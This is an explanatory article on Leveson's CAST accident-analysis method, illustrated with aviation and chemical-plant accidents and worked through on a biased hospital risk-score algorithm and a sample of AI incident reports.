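# Using CAST to analyse AI incidents

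## What CAST is and the control theory behind it

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for working out why an accident happened. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Her group's publication list at MIT shows later uses in medical testing, naval shipyards and helicopter regulation. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or machines, and asks why each controller's commands did not keep the system safe. CAST is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, and broken parts are one of several sources of inadequate control.

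Older safety engineering tools treat accidents as the result of failures. Fault tree analysis, for instance, works backwards from an accident through the component failures and human errors that could combine to produce it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says most of these tools are 50 to 70 years old and argues that they miss many of the causes that now matter. Software, for example, doesn't wear out or jam as a valve does. It does what its developers intended, and that behaviour turns out to be unsafe in the system that contains it.

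### The Learjet accident of 2008

On the night of 19 September 2008, a Learjet 60 business jet began its takeoff at Columbia, South Carolina, on badly underinflated tyres. The first tyre broke apart just after the aeroplane passed the speed above which a crew should normally continue the takeoff. The captain hesitated, then decided to stop. She raised the levers for reverse thrust, which turns the engines' exhaust forwards to slow the aeroplane, and at first the reversers opened as commanded.

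The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next few seconds in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010). Flying tyre fragments damaged the circuit that signals whether the aeroplane's weight is on its wheels, and the signal changed to "air". The reversers closed, and the engine computers treated the levers, still at full reverse, as a request for forward thrust at close to takeoff power. The aeroplane was about 2,500 feet from the end of the runway and moving at 123 knots when it began to speed up. It ran off the end, crossed a road, hit an embankment and burned. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died.

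Learjet's engineers deliberately designed the reversers to close when almost any signal was missing, because a reverser that opens in flight can make an aeroplane hard to control. John Thomas, who works with Leveson at MIT, uses the case for teaching. Thomas (2020) writes in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* that the control system "operated exactly as designed".

That is true of the control logic but not of the whole aeroplane, since tyres burst and wiring broke. The NTSB gave the probable cause as poor tyre maintenance and the captain's late decision to stop, and listed the reverser design among the contributing factors. It could not determine whether the crew would have stopped in time without the surge of forward thrust. So the case supports a fairly narrow point, that the software that made the braking aeroplane accelerate met its specification, and more reliable software of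 the same design would have done the same thing.

A purer example is the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, an automatic protection system shut the line to the flare, the tower that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas that was building up pressure in the reactor. Leveson points out that every safety device worked as designed until the reactor burst.

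### The control loop

STAMP describes both accidents with one small diagram that control engineers would recognise. A controller sends control actions, such as commands or settings, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback and other information to maintain a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state and how that state can change. It then uses a control algorithm, which is whatever decision rule or habit it follows, to choose the next control action based on the process model. The process model may be a few variables in software, and engineers call it a mental model when the controller is a person.

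The Learjet's engine computers fit this loop, although this is an illustration based on the NTSB's findings, not a published CAST analysis. The controlled process was the engines and their reversers. Feedback came from the weight-on-wheels switches and the cockpit levers. The fact that mattered in the process model was whether the aeroplane was in the air or on the ground. The model wrongly showed it in the air, so the control algorithm did what was right for an aeroplane in flight.

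The pilots were controllers too, and their feedback was hardly better. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009), issued while the investigation was still running, reported that the levers stayed in the full-reverse position after the reversers had closed. The only lasting sign of the change was that two white lights were no longer lit. To cut the thrust, the captain had to push the reverse levers down, which a pilot trying to stop would be very unlikely to think of. She and the computers each acted sensibly, given a wrong model of the aircraft's state.

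### From the machine up to the legislature

An operator controls the machine, a company controls the operator, a regulator controls the company, and a legislature controls the regulator. Each level constrains the one below it, by means ranging from a lever movement to a statute, and needs feedback from below to know whether the constraints hold. Together, these loops form the control structure. Leveson gives each controller in it a responsibility, the authority to act on it, and a line of accountability. She also divides the structure into a side that develops the system and a side that operates it, and the two have to inform each other.

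In the Learjet case, the charter firm Global Exec Aviation was on the operating side. The aeroplane's tyres lost about 2 per cent of their pressure a day, and the firm had probably not checked them for three weeks. The NTSB calculated that they were about 36 per cent low. The manual called for replacing any tyre that had been run 15 per cent low. The pilots could not have detected the low pressure by eye. Learjet, on the development side, had printed the advice to check the pressure daily under the heading "Practices and Tips".

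Learjet and its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), were higher in the control structure, and both had received feedback about this problem years earlier. In 2001 another Learjet 60 hit deer while landing in Alabama. The same kind of switch was damaged, and the reversers closed while thrust rose. Learjet changed the circuit, but the constraint that it and the FAA drew from the accident was too narrow. The new circuit protected only an aeroplane that had already flown, so one that rejected its takeoff was as exposed as before. The NTSB faulted Learjet's safety analysis and the FAA's review of it.

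Money and law affect how much people at the upper levels of control can find out about the levels below. Leveson reports that in the Moerdijk case the Dutch authorities relied on companies to find their own shortcomings, at least partly because resources were short. Inspectors confirmed that the right documents existed and made a few spot checks. She argues that weaknesses of this kind deserve the most attention because they apply across a whole industry, while the events that trigger an accident are usually specific to that accident.

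### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Thomas's examples include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission and damage to a reputation, so the method is not limited to physical harm. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. For the Learjet, the hazard was an aeroplane moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway. The embankment turned this hazard into a loss, whereas flat, empty ground beyond the runway might have spared everyone on board.

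A safety constraint is a condition a system must meet to avoid a hazard. For example, the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a certain value, or an aircraft's engines must not produce forward thrust while the crew is commanding reverse thrust on the ground. Leveson defines risk by how strongly the controls enforce such constraints, whereas the usual definition multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity.

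*Unsafe Communication* summarises Leveson's definition of an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It can take four forms: a controller doesn't give an action that safety requires; gives one that is dangerous; gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops one too soon or continues it too long. Thomas writes each unsafe control action as a sentence that names the controller, the action and the context, such as "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". The context matters most, because the same command is harmless when the vehicle is stopped in a garage. Adding "shall not" to the sentence turns it into a constraint on that controller.

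Why would a controller do such a thing, or why would a sound command have no effect? The theory offers several places to look:

- Nobody has set the constraint. Tests had once shown that the catalyst at Moerdijk did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that warmed the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the test.
- Nothing carries out the command. Three containment valves at Moerdijk were supposed to close by remote control. They needed someone to work them by hand, and the fire kept people away.
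- Feedback is missing, wrong or late. When American Airlines flight 191 lost its left engine on takeoff in 1979, flaps on the front edge of the left wing retracted, and the speed below which that wing would stall rose from 124 to 159 knots. The pilot followed the standard procedure and slowed to 153. The engine that had fallen off had powered the captain's stall warning.
- The process model is wrong. Moerdijk's operators took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal startup, thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and added heat.
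- Controllers fail to coordinate. On Asiana flight 214, which hit a sea wall short of the runway in 2013, one pilot asked for two switches to be off and the other answered "okay" but left one on. The automatic throttle therefore stayed at idle while the first pilot raised the nose and counted on it to add power.

These overlap a good deal. Poor feedback is the most common cause of a wrong process model, and the Asiana pilot had both. Analysts use the list as a set of prompts, because an accident can fall under more than one heading.

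### Why CAST does not look for a root cause

Leveson (2004) argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that a chain of events has no natural beginning, because an investigator can always add an earlier link. The "root cause" that many investigators look for, the event that set off the others, is therefore wherever they choose to stop. Investigators who aim to assign blame tend to stop at the first person or thing they can blame.

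Leveson's example is an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot was cleared to approach via a radio beacon named Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Nobody disputes these facts, but Leveson lists seven explanations that would connect them, including a check the crew skipped, a chart and a database with different codes for the same beacon, a gap in the airline's training, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. Each explains the full sequence, so the choice between them depends more on the investigator than on the crash.

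The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the habit "root cause seduction" and compare its results to whack-a-mole, in which people fix the symptom and then have the same accident again. Learjet's circuit change after 2001 fits that description closely.

An analyst using CAST looks for why each unsafe action seemed reasonable at the time to whoever took it. In the Learjet 60 accident, the analyst would start from the captain's late decision to reject the takeoff and look for what explains it. She had about 35 hours in the Learjet 60, only eight of them in command, and the NTSB judged the industry's training for tyre failures inadequate. Good investigators hardly need CAST to look for such explanations. The NTSB examined all of these factors, and Leveson credits the Dutch Safety Board with going well beyond a list of failures at Moerdijk.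 CAST makes the search systematic by applying it to each controller in turn. The analyst still has to decide where to stop, including how high the control structure reaches and whom to leave out of it.

### CAST and STPA

People often confuse CAST with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a related method that is also based on STAMP and uses the same diagrams. Analysts use STPA to find out what could go wrong, ideally before anyone builds the system. They define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, model the control structure, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out scenarios that would produce them. CAST is a five-step method for explaining a loss or near miss that has already happened.

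The difference also affects how far evidence for one method carries over to the other. Leveson's 2026 paper describes a blind comparison at a fertiliser plant by Faisal Jamal and colleagues, including Thomas. Before the plant started up, experts in HAZOP, the process industry's standard way of searching a design for dangerous deviations, analysed the system and recommended 436 actions. They missed the need for a valve cutoff that later played a part in a hydrogen fire. After the fire, an STPA team that did not know about it analysed the same system, using only information from before start-up. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and anticipated the causes of the fire. This is a good result for STPA, although Thomas, who helped produce it, is a leading proponent of the method. It is weak evidence for CAST, because CAST analysts always know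 that the accident happened.

### Origins, and the move to AI

Leveson came to safety from computer science, after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a "software safety" problem on a torpedo. By about 2000 she was discouraged, having watched engineers apply old techniques to software-heavy systems for twenty years with little success (Leveson, 2011, *Engineering a Safer World*). She drew on the System Safety movement in 1950s American aerospace and on the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had studied how ordinary pressure to raise productivity and cut costs makes accidents more likely.

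The 2004 paper set out the new model, and the 2011 book gave STPA and CAST a chapter each. Leveson published a handbook for STPA with Thomas in 2018 and one for CAST in 2019. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019), a review in *Safety Science*, counted STAMP with CAST among four widely used systems methods for analysing accidents. In 2026 Leveson restated the theory for process engineers, essentially unchanged, and conceded that scientific comparisons in their industry "are only beginning".

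The approach suits AI, and analysts have applied it there. When a machine-learning model gives a dangerous output, investigators usually can't find a broken part, because the model is doing what its training led it to do. People supervise it, often with poor feedback, and companies and regulators decide where it may run. STAMP already covered all of this before AI arrived. Leveson expects AI in process control to worsen the difficulties that operators already have in supervising automation. MIT's list includes a 2023 STPA by Ryan Bowers and Thomas of an aircraft controlled by a neural network, and a 2025 STPA of health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including programs that advise clinicians. The 2025 study traced recurring weaknesses to causes such as unused feedback and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for.

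One part of the loop is harder to apply to neural networks. The Learjet's computers had a signal for "air" or "ground", and investigators could establish when it changed, but a neural network seldom has a variable that anyone can read that way.

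## The five steps of CAST, worked through on a hospital risk score

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems ration them, using commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind and found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected for extra help. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5 per cent without the disparity.

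The software predicted what each patient would cost and used that as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them at the same level of illness, and the software ranked them lower. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), it predicted costs equally well for both groups, so anyone looking for a malfunction would have found none. The figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) repeats from the original paper, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe the design as typical of the industry.

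Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, used CAST to explain how this happened. Both are data scientists at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their analysis fills about fifteen slides, so it is easy to follow but thin in places. A much longer published CAST helps with those parts. For *Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) of an Adverse Event*, Harrington, Thomas and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 people to investigate a blood test that clinicians at an American hospital overlooked.

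### Step 1: Assemble basic information

The analyst begins by naming the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that the system violated. Walsh and Schulker give one of each:

- **Loss:** loss of life, or injury.
- **Hazard:** the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the care programme.
- **Safety constraint:** the system must enrol high-risk patients in the care programme.

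Each line involves a choice. Obermeyer and colleagues reported a disparity in illness and in access to help, so it is reasonable to infer that death or injury follows when sick people go without care. An analyst could equally have defined the loss as a benefit wrongly withheld. The constraint might then be that patients who are equally ill must have an equal chance of enrolment. That version names what went wrong, and a hospital can meet it on any budget. A hospital with limited places cannot enrol every high-risk patient, and the constraint in the slides would not distinguish a programme that turned patients away evenly from one that turned away mostly Black patients.

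The slides also describe the hazard in the past tense, as an event rather than a state of the system. Harrington and colleagues defined their hazard as a patient receiving less than the acceptable standard of care, which covers the overlooked blood test and many other things. They wrote four constraints for it, one of which requires that somebody be able to tell when care has fallen short. The risk-score analysis has no such constraint, although its later steps show that nobody could see how the algorithm was performing.

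Next comes the list of events closest to the loss. Walsh and Schulker have six:

1. Health systems set up programmes to treat patients with complex needs before they get worse.
2. The programmes are costly, so only a limited number of people can join.
3. Developers trained a machine-learning model on past insurance claims to predict future costs, as a proxy for medical need.
4. Hospitals used the model to give patients risk scores.
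5. The system automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.
6. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

An event list is a starting point. Harrington and colleagues put a column of questions beside theirs. For example, next to the entry for the afternoon when the laboratory returned the results, they asked who had reviewed them. When their sources disagreed about the order of three later events, they kept the disagreement in the table and asked how the hospital had collected its information.

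The risk-score list has no such column, but the questions are easy to supply. Who chose cost as the measure, and did they compare it with any others? Who set the two percentiles, and why? Did the hospitals adopt the software to help the sickest patients or to hold down spending? If they wanted to hold down spending, cost was their actual target rather than a proxy, and the analysis needs to include the conflict between the two goals.

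Beginners often assign fault in the list. They write "The provider missed the low result" instead of "The result, 0.5, reached the provider at 4.14 p.m.", which records what happened without blaming anyone.

### Step 2: Model the control structure

In Walsh and Schulker's diagram, the patients are the controlled process. Administrators approve or reject the algorithm, and machine-learning engineers train it on historic claims. The algorithm receives clinical data, enrols or releases patients, and refers some to doctors. Doctors also receive clinical data and enrol or release patients. The algorithm is a learned controller because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The diagram shows training as a single arrow, though training is itself a control loop.

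The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend deciding whom to include by starting at the physical process and asking which controls on it were inadequate. The analyst then adds a controller only when the analysis needs it to explain an inadequacy already found. In the notes' example, Comair flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, and that runway was too short.

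Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, did the analysis. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, so he moved up to the crew, who believed that they were on the right runway. Their airport chart did not match the taxiways, which were under construction. He then looked at everyone who might have told them about the mismatch: the airline, the chart publisher, the national office that distributes notices to pilots, the airport authority and the regulator. He included the tower controller, who might have noticed the aircraft in the wrong place. The controller was working alone and short of sleep, so Nelson also included the people who set staffing and overtime.

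The same procedure would probably have taken the risk-score analysis further. Walsh and Schulker drew their boundary around the healthcare system and stopped at the administrators and engineers. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the software as a commercial product, so at least some of those engineers presumably worked for a supplier with managers, other customers and a sales department. The analysis includes none of these, and it also leaves out regulators and the insurers who produced the claims data. Analysts can recommend changes only to the controllers they include, so Walsh and Schulker make no recommendations about how hospitals buy such software or who checks it before sale. By contrast, the blood-test analysis covers ten controllers, from the clinician who saw the patient before surgery up to regulators and accreditation agencies.

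Choosing the right level of detail is also difficult. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried CAST with its own staff, and *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that one point of confusion was "keeping things at the appropriate level". Experts used to detail were the most likely to struggle. The suggested remedy is to practise on an accident from an unfamiliar industry. In an AI incident, analysts would be tempted to draw every stage of the data processing and leave the hospital as one box. The trial also favoured teams of about four or more people with mixed backgrounds. A team for this case would need someone who has trained models, someone who has worked on a ward and, preferably, someone who knows how the hospital signs contracts.

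### Step 3: Analyse each component

For each controller, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, what it did that contributed to the loss, and why. MIT OpenCourseWare separates the reasons into the context of the decision and the flaws in the controller's process model, while Walsh and Schulker keep the two together.

| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
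| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | The model was a black box; no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Machine-learning engineers | Create a model that distributes those resources effectively | Chose the proxy | Limited awareness of the medical and social context; no better measure available; no feedback from use |
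| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | It predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The model made assignments automatically; they trusted it; they showed a similar bias |

The reasons column is the hardest to fill in well, because the analyst already knows the outcome. Much can depend on it, as the blood-test case shows. A woman being treated for breast cancer had tests before surgery. Her level of cortisol, a hormone from the adrenal glands, was 0.5, which is dangerously low, but nobody at the hospital acted on it. Ten days later, a cardiologist elsewhere noticed the problem in the same results. The woman recovered and had her operation.

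The hospital's own investigation concluded that the clinician in presurgical testing had rushed and lacked expertise in reading cortisol levels. It recommended reminding staff to review results carefully.

Thomas, Harrington and Leveson (2026), in *Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event*, asked instead what that clinician had seen. The results screen showed abnormal values in red and normal ones in black. Cortisol has two normal ranges, 5 to 25 for a morning sample and 3 to 12 for an afternoon one, so the hospital had not set up the software to flag the test. The cortisol result of 0.5 therefore appeared in black, although the software had not checked it. The normal ranges appeared only when someone moved the cursor over an asterisk. The clinician believed that the system would flag a low value, as it did for most tests, and took the black figure as normal. In all, five clinicians had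 failed to make the diagnosis, which is hard to explain by one person's haste.

It is worth adding that 0.5 lies below both ranges. The software could have flagged it without knowing the time of day.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes advise analysts to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to be suspicious of sentences containing "should have" or "could have". Such sentences describe what a person did not do, so they can't explain what the person did. The analyst looks for the person's competing goals, the unwritten rules of the workplace and the other demands on the person's attention. The notes also distinguish information that was available, as the cortisol ranges were, from information that a person could readily observe.

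"The administrators should have checked the scores by race" is this kind of sentence, and it is easy to write after 2019. The reasons in the table are better. Administrators could not see how the score worked, and nobody was sending them results. Other entries need another round of questions. "Limited awareness of the medical and social context" describes a shortcoming in the engineers, just as "lacked expertise" did for the clinician. It does not explain why nobody had told them about that context. "Showed a similar bias" is an accusation. It may well be true, but the slides have no figures to support it and do not describe what doctors could see when they made their choices.

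One reason Walsh and Schulker give for the engineers' choice of target is that the engineers had no better measure of medical need, but they later recommend using one, the number of active chronic conditions. The engineers may have had no access to those data, in which case the hospital has to share them, or they may never have thought to ask, in which case somebody has to question the choice of target. An interview could establish which explanation is right, but Walsh and Schulker mention none in the slides, so beliefs such as "trusted the model" are the analysts' inferences.

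The algorithm's row has the shortest explanation, and it mostly restates the error. That is fine if the analysis continues to the people who chose the target. Stopping at the model would be like ending a plane crash investigation at the pilot. The finding would be "the algorithm was biased", and a hospital might respond by retraining it on more data. But the model already predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. More claims data would have improved its predictions of cost, which was the wrong target.

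### Step 4: Find flaws in the structure as a whole

After examining each controller separately, the analyst looks for problems that don't belong to any single one, and Walsh and Schulker find three.

**The algorithm had a great deal of authority.** It enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile without any human decision. The paper lists other arrangements, in which the algorithm could recommend a decision to the doctor, give the doctor only a score, point out risk factors, or audit decisions doctors had already made.

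Step 3 listed missing feedback separately for administrators and engineers. The whole diagram shows that doctors lacked it too, so no human controller had a regular way to learn that the scores were wrong. The proposed measure is the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients.

The choice of measure matters more than the slides suggest. If the hospital had monitored the score by comparing predicted costs with actual costs, the results would have looked fine for both groups every month. Counting chronic conditions would have revealed the gap, provided that someone compared patients of different races who had the same score. But the hazard concerns the people the programme turned away, and a count covering only enrolled patients would not directly measure their health. A hospital would therefore want the same count for patients just below the threshold.

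**Engineers and hospital staff did not share what they knew.** Administrators and doctors did not know how the model assigned scores, but they knew things about patients and access to care that could have improved its design. The engineers' limited awareness, which their row left unexplained, was partly due to this missing connection, so informing the engineers better would fix the problem only temporarily.

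*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes similar gaps and adds the ethics and compliance staff, whom the diagram leaves out and who may not have known how to audit an algorithm for differences between groups. This is the paper's interpretation, not evidence of what happened at the hospital, but it could prompt an analyst to ask whether anyone was responsible for such audits.

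Harrington and colleagues used a longer set of headings at this step, including safety culture, changes over time, economic pressure and regulation. Economic pressure would have been worth pursuing for the risk score. The event list records that the programme's cost limited the number of places, but the analysis doesn't discuss this further. Because places were scarce, a ranking error could deprive a patient of care. A low score would have done much less damage if there had been room for everyone who needed a place.

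### Step 5: Create an improvement programme

The last step turns the findings into recommendations. Walsh and Schulker make four:

1. Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
2. Train the model to predict something else, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish the algorithm's decisions, with patients' identities removed.
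4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between people and the model.

A recommendation changes the system, so the analyst has to check whether it could create new hazards. The hospital in the blood-test case introduced one after its first investigation, when it changed the software to flag cortisol values but always used the morning range of 5 to 25. Thomas and colleagues point out that this produces errors in both directions for afternoon samples: the software doesn't flag a value of 15, which is too high, but does flag a value of 4, which is normal. Clinicians who had learned that the software didn't check cortisol would now see a range printed beside the result and have good reason to believe it.

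Changing the target has the best evidence behind it. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity to the choice of cost as the target, and according to the 2026 paper on health literacy, they later built a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. A model trained on a count of chronic conditions could still have a smaller version of the same bias, because a condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses on file. The inputs also need checking. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) studies how the choice of risk factors in this same programme affects which patients a score identifies.

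Publishing results would close the feedback gap if the hospital published the right ones. Expert panels are limited by what their members know. Doctors are the obvious subject-matter experts, but according to step 3, they showed a similar bias to the model, so a panel of doctors might have approved cost as a target without questioning it. The call for diverse membership helps with this. Giving the panel data on how sick patients were at each score would also help, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity in those data.

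The fourth recommendation is the one most people would suggest, which is to have doctors make the decisions if the algorithm is unfair. Walsh and Schulker say that such alternatives would work only if doctors don't have the same bias. They conclude more generally that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what a machine does, doesn't remove the risk. The person may trust the machine too much or make the same mistake independently.

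Doctors already evaluated the patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and the disparity persisted. Patients below the 55th percentile had no automatic route to a doctor, so even a perfectly fair doctor would not have seen them through this system. Giving doctors the final decision while keeping the score as a filter would still leave those patients without that route.

Using the algorithm to audit doctors is no safer if it still predicts cost. It would give a low score to a sick patient with low bills, so it would not flag a doctor who passed that patient over. To find out how large the doctors' bias is, a hospital could compare how ill Black and white patients were among those doctors accepted from the middle band. It could also send doctors a random sample of patients from below the 55th percentile to see whom they would have picked. Neither test is in the slides, but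 either would be sensible before redesigning anything around doctors' judgement.

None of the four recommendations specifies who should carry it out or how to tell whether it worked. This hardly matters in a short demonstration, but it would in a real investigation, because a recommendation without an owner or feedback has the same defect as the control structure it is meant to repair.

### Coding a hundred incidents

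The same slides contain a broader study, which Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025) had already presented in March that year, with funding from the US Department of Defense. The team assigned losses and hazards to 100 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near harm from AI in use. The risk score is number 124 in that database.

They selected entries using labels that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, had applied to part of the database. They kept incidents in which AI played a meaningful role and a specific person or organisation suffered, or nearly suffered, injury, loss or damage. They do not explain in the slides how they got from that filter to 100 incidents.

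The team found seven kinds of loss and fourteen kinds of hazard. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These occurred mostly with AI that moves, such as vehicles, and sometimes with software that supports medical decisions. A common cause was failing to keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mainly where software supports decisions in social services, courts and workplaces. The typical hazard in those settings was that someone was wrongly sanctioned or denied a benefit they should have received.

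Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI. Vehicle collisions and lost benefits predate machine learning, so an investigator can borrow losses and hazards from older work in the same field for the first step of a CAST on an AI incident. They suggest that the differences specific to AI may appear later in the analysis, in the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the remedies. The coding does not test that suggestion, because the slides give totals only for losses and hazards and work through the unsafe actions of just one incident. The slides also give no measure of whether a second coder would have arrived at the same seven and fourteen.

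A sample like this can show that certain kinds of harm have happened repeatedly, with systems that have no moving parts as well as with robots and cars. It can't show how often they happen, because no incident database counts the journeys and decisions that went well. "Most common" means most common among the entries that passed the filter, which favours collisions because it required tangible harm to a specific person.

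The database also depends on somebody noticing an incident. A car crash has witnesses, but no patient could have known that the risk score had ranked a sicker person below a healthier one, and no doctor was in a position to see this across thousands of scores. The score's entry, incident 124, consists largely of press coverage of Obermeyer and colleagues' study, and it would not exist without a research team that had access to the records.

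## What a neural network's process model can mean in an accident analysis

Walsh and Schulker could describe what the hospital's doctors trusted and what its administrators could not have known, but they could say much less about the algorithm. A CAST analyst tries to establish what each controller's process model contained when the controller acted, and how that content got there. When the controller is a neural network, it is often unclear what would count as an answer.

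### Where software keeps its picture of the world

Leveson defines a process model by its function, so anything a controller uses to keep track of its process counts. In conventional software, named variables can serve this function. Investigators could trace the wrong value of the Learjet's "air" or "ground" signal to a damaged circuit, so they could establish both what state the controller's process model held and why.

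Many driving systems keep a list of the objects around the car, with a type, position and speed for each. If the car records the list, an analyst can see how the software classified each object, as investigators did after Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash. The list may show that the software labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle, but it doesn't explain why, because a neural network produced the label and no variable records the reason.

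Other networks have no list. Engineers can train a network by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The trained network can map sensor readings directly to steering or thrust. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that the control logic is spread across the whole network, which makes the reasoning behind any one action hard to isolate. The network may well contain something that tracks where the obstacles are. That would be its process model by Leveson's definition, although nobody designed or labelled it.

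An analyst can look for a language model's process model in its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers set by training. They contain general knowledge and normally stay the same between conversations. The context is the text the model has received and produced so far, including any notes or memory that an agent program feeds back to it. The analyst can read the context word for word to learn what information reached the model. How the model interpreted that information depends on both the context and the weights, and is not stated in either.

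CAST separates a controller's beliefs from its way of deciding, as does *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the danger that people lose control of AI. Faults in each need different repairs. Suppose a driverless forklift passes too close to a worker. Better information would help if its software had classified the worker as a traffic cone, but not if it had identified the worker correctly and left too little room. In a network that maps images directly to steering commands, either fault can produce the same collision.

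### Inferring the belief from behaviour

An analyst who can't read a network's process model can test the network and infer the model from its behaviour. Senczyszyn and colleagues do something similar in their version of STPA for networks that nobody can divide into separate control elements. They replace the usual model of the controller with the phases of its mission. Their example is a delivery drone that must fly through a forest, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop its load within half a metre of a target. They trained it on the whole task for 20 million time steps, then split the mission into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) to test each one separately.

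Their method then tests the drone by adding noise to its sensors, blocking up to half of its field of view, delaying its responses and varying the wind up to 40 miles an hour. The results lead to recommended limits on where the drone may fly and changes to its training. If landings go wrong in wind, for example, the engineers might train it in more varied wind and penalise hard touchdowns.

After an accident, an analyst could apply the same idea to a narrower question by replaying the recorded inputs with one detail changed. This requires the recording, the exact version of the network that was running, and a simulator accurate enough to show what would have happened next.

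Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their approach is that they cannot fully interpret the network's decisions, so they look for statistical correlations between conditions and unsafe behaviour. Engineers can use a correlation with wind to decide when to ground the drone, but not to determine whether it misjudged its height or judged it correctly and descended too fast. An analyst who writes "the drone believed it was higher than it was" has picked one of several explanations that fit the test results.

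### Moving the question outside the network

Analysts can also treat the network as a sensor that feeds another controller, which avoids the question of what the network believed. They then examine the process model of the person or program that reads the sensor. The hospital's risk score worked this way for patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, because a doctor received the score and made the decision. An analyst needs to know what score the doctor saw, what other information was available, and how large the score's errors were for similar patients. The analyst would probably recommend a second, independent source of information and a rule for handling doubtful scores.

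The comparison with a thermometer can mislead, though. Makers usually state an instrument's error across its range, but a network's errors can be concentrated in one group of people or one kind of scene even when its average error is low. The risk score's errors about need mainly affected Black patients. Above the 97th percentile, no doctor was involved, so the score was also a controller. An analyst who drew it only as a sensor would have left the decision out of the diagram.

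When software has separate parts for perception and decision, the analyst can examine what passed between them. This requires a timestamped log of the labels, positions and confidence scores that perception produced, and the rule that the decision software applied to them. The log often shows which part to repair. Perception may have reported a person too late, or the decision software may have ignored a timely report because its confidence score was low.

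The dividing line can also hide a fault for which neither side is responsible. If the list of permitted labels has no entry for a person on a stretcher, the perception system will output the closest label it has, and each team can show that its own part met the specification. For a network trained end to end, the dividing line exists only in the analyst's diagram. The analyst might then recommend building a real one, but this is a redesign and may reduce performance, since Senczyszyn and colleagues note that end-to-end training can produce better controllers.

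A fourth approach is to look for the wrong belief in the people who designed the system. Leveson says that most losses involving software come from errors in its requirements, such as a wrong assumption about the controlled system or a state that nobody planned for. In her account of the Moerdijk explosion, both designers and operators believed that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene. She calls the hazard analysts' incorrect mental model an important causal factor, and says the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations.

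The evidence for this approach comes from requirements, test plans, risk assessments, and interviews with engineers about them. The approach suits neural networks because analysts don't have to examine the network's internals. They usually recommend writing the assumption down and assigning someone to check whether it still holds. Leveson suggests, for example, that a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have warned Shell of the growing risk.

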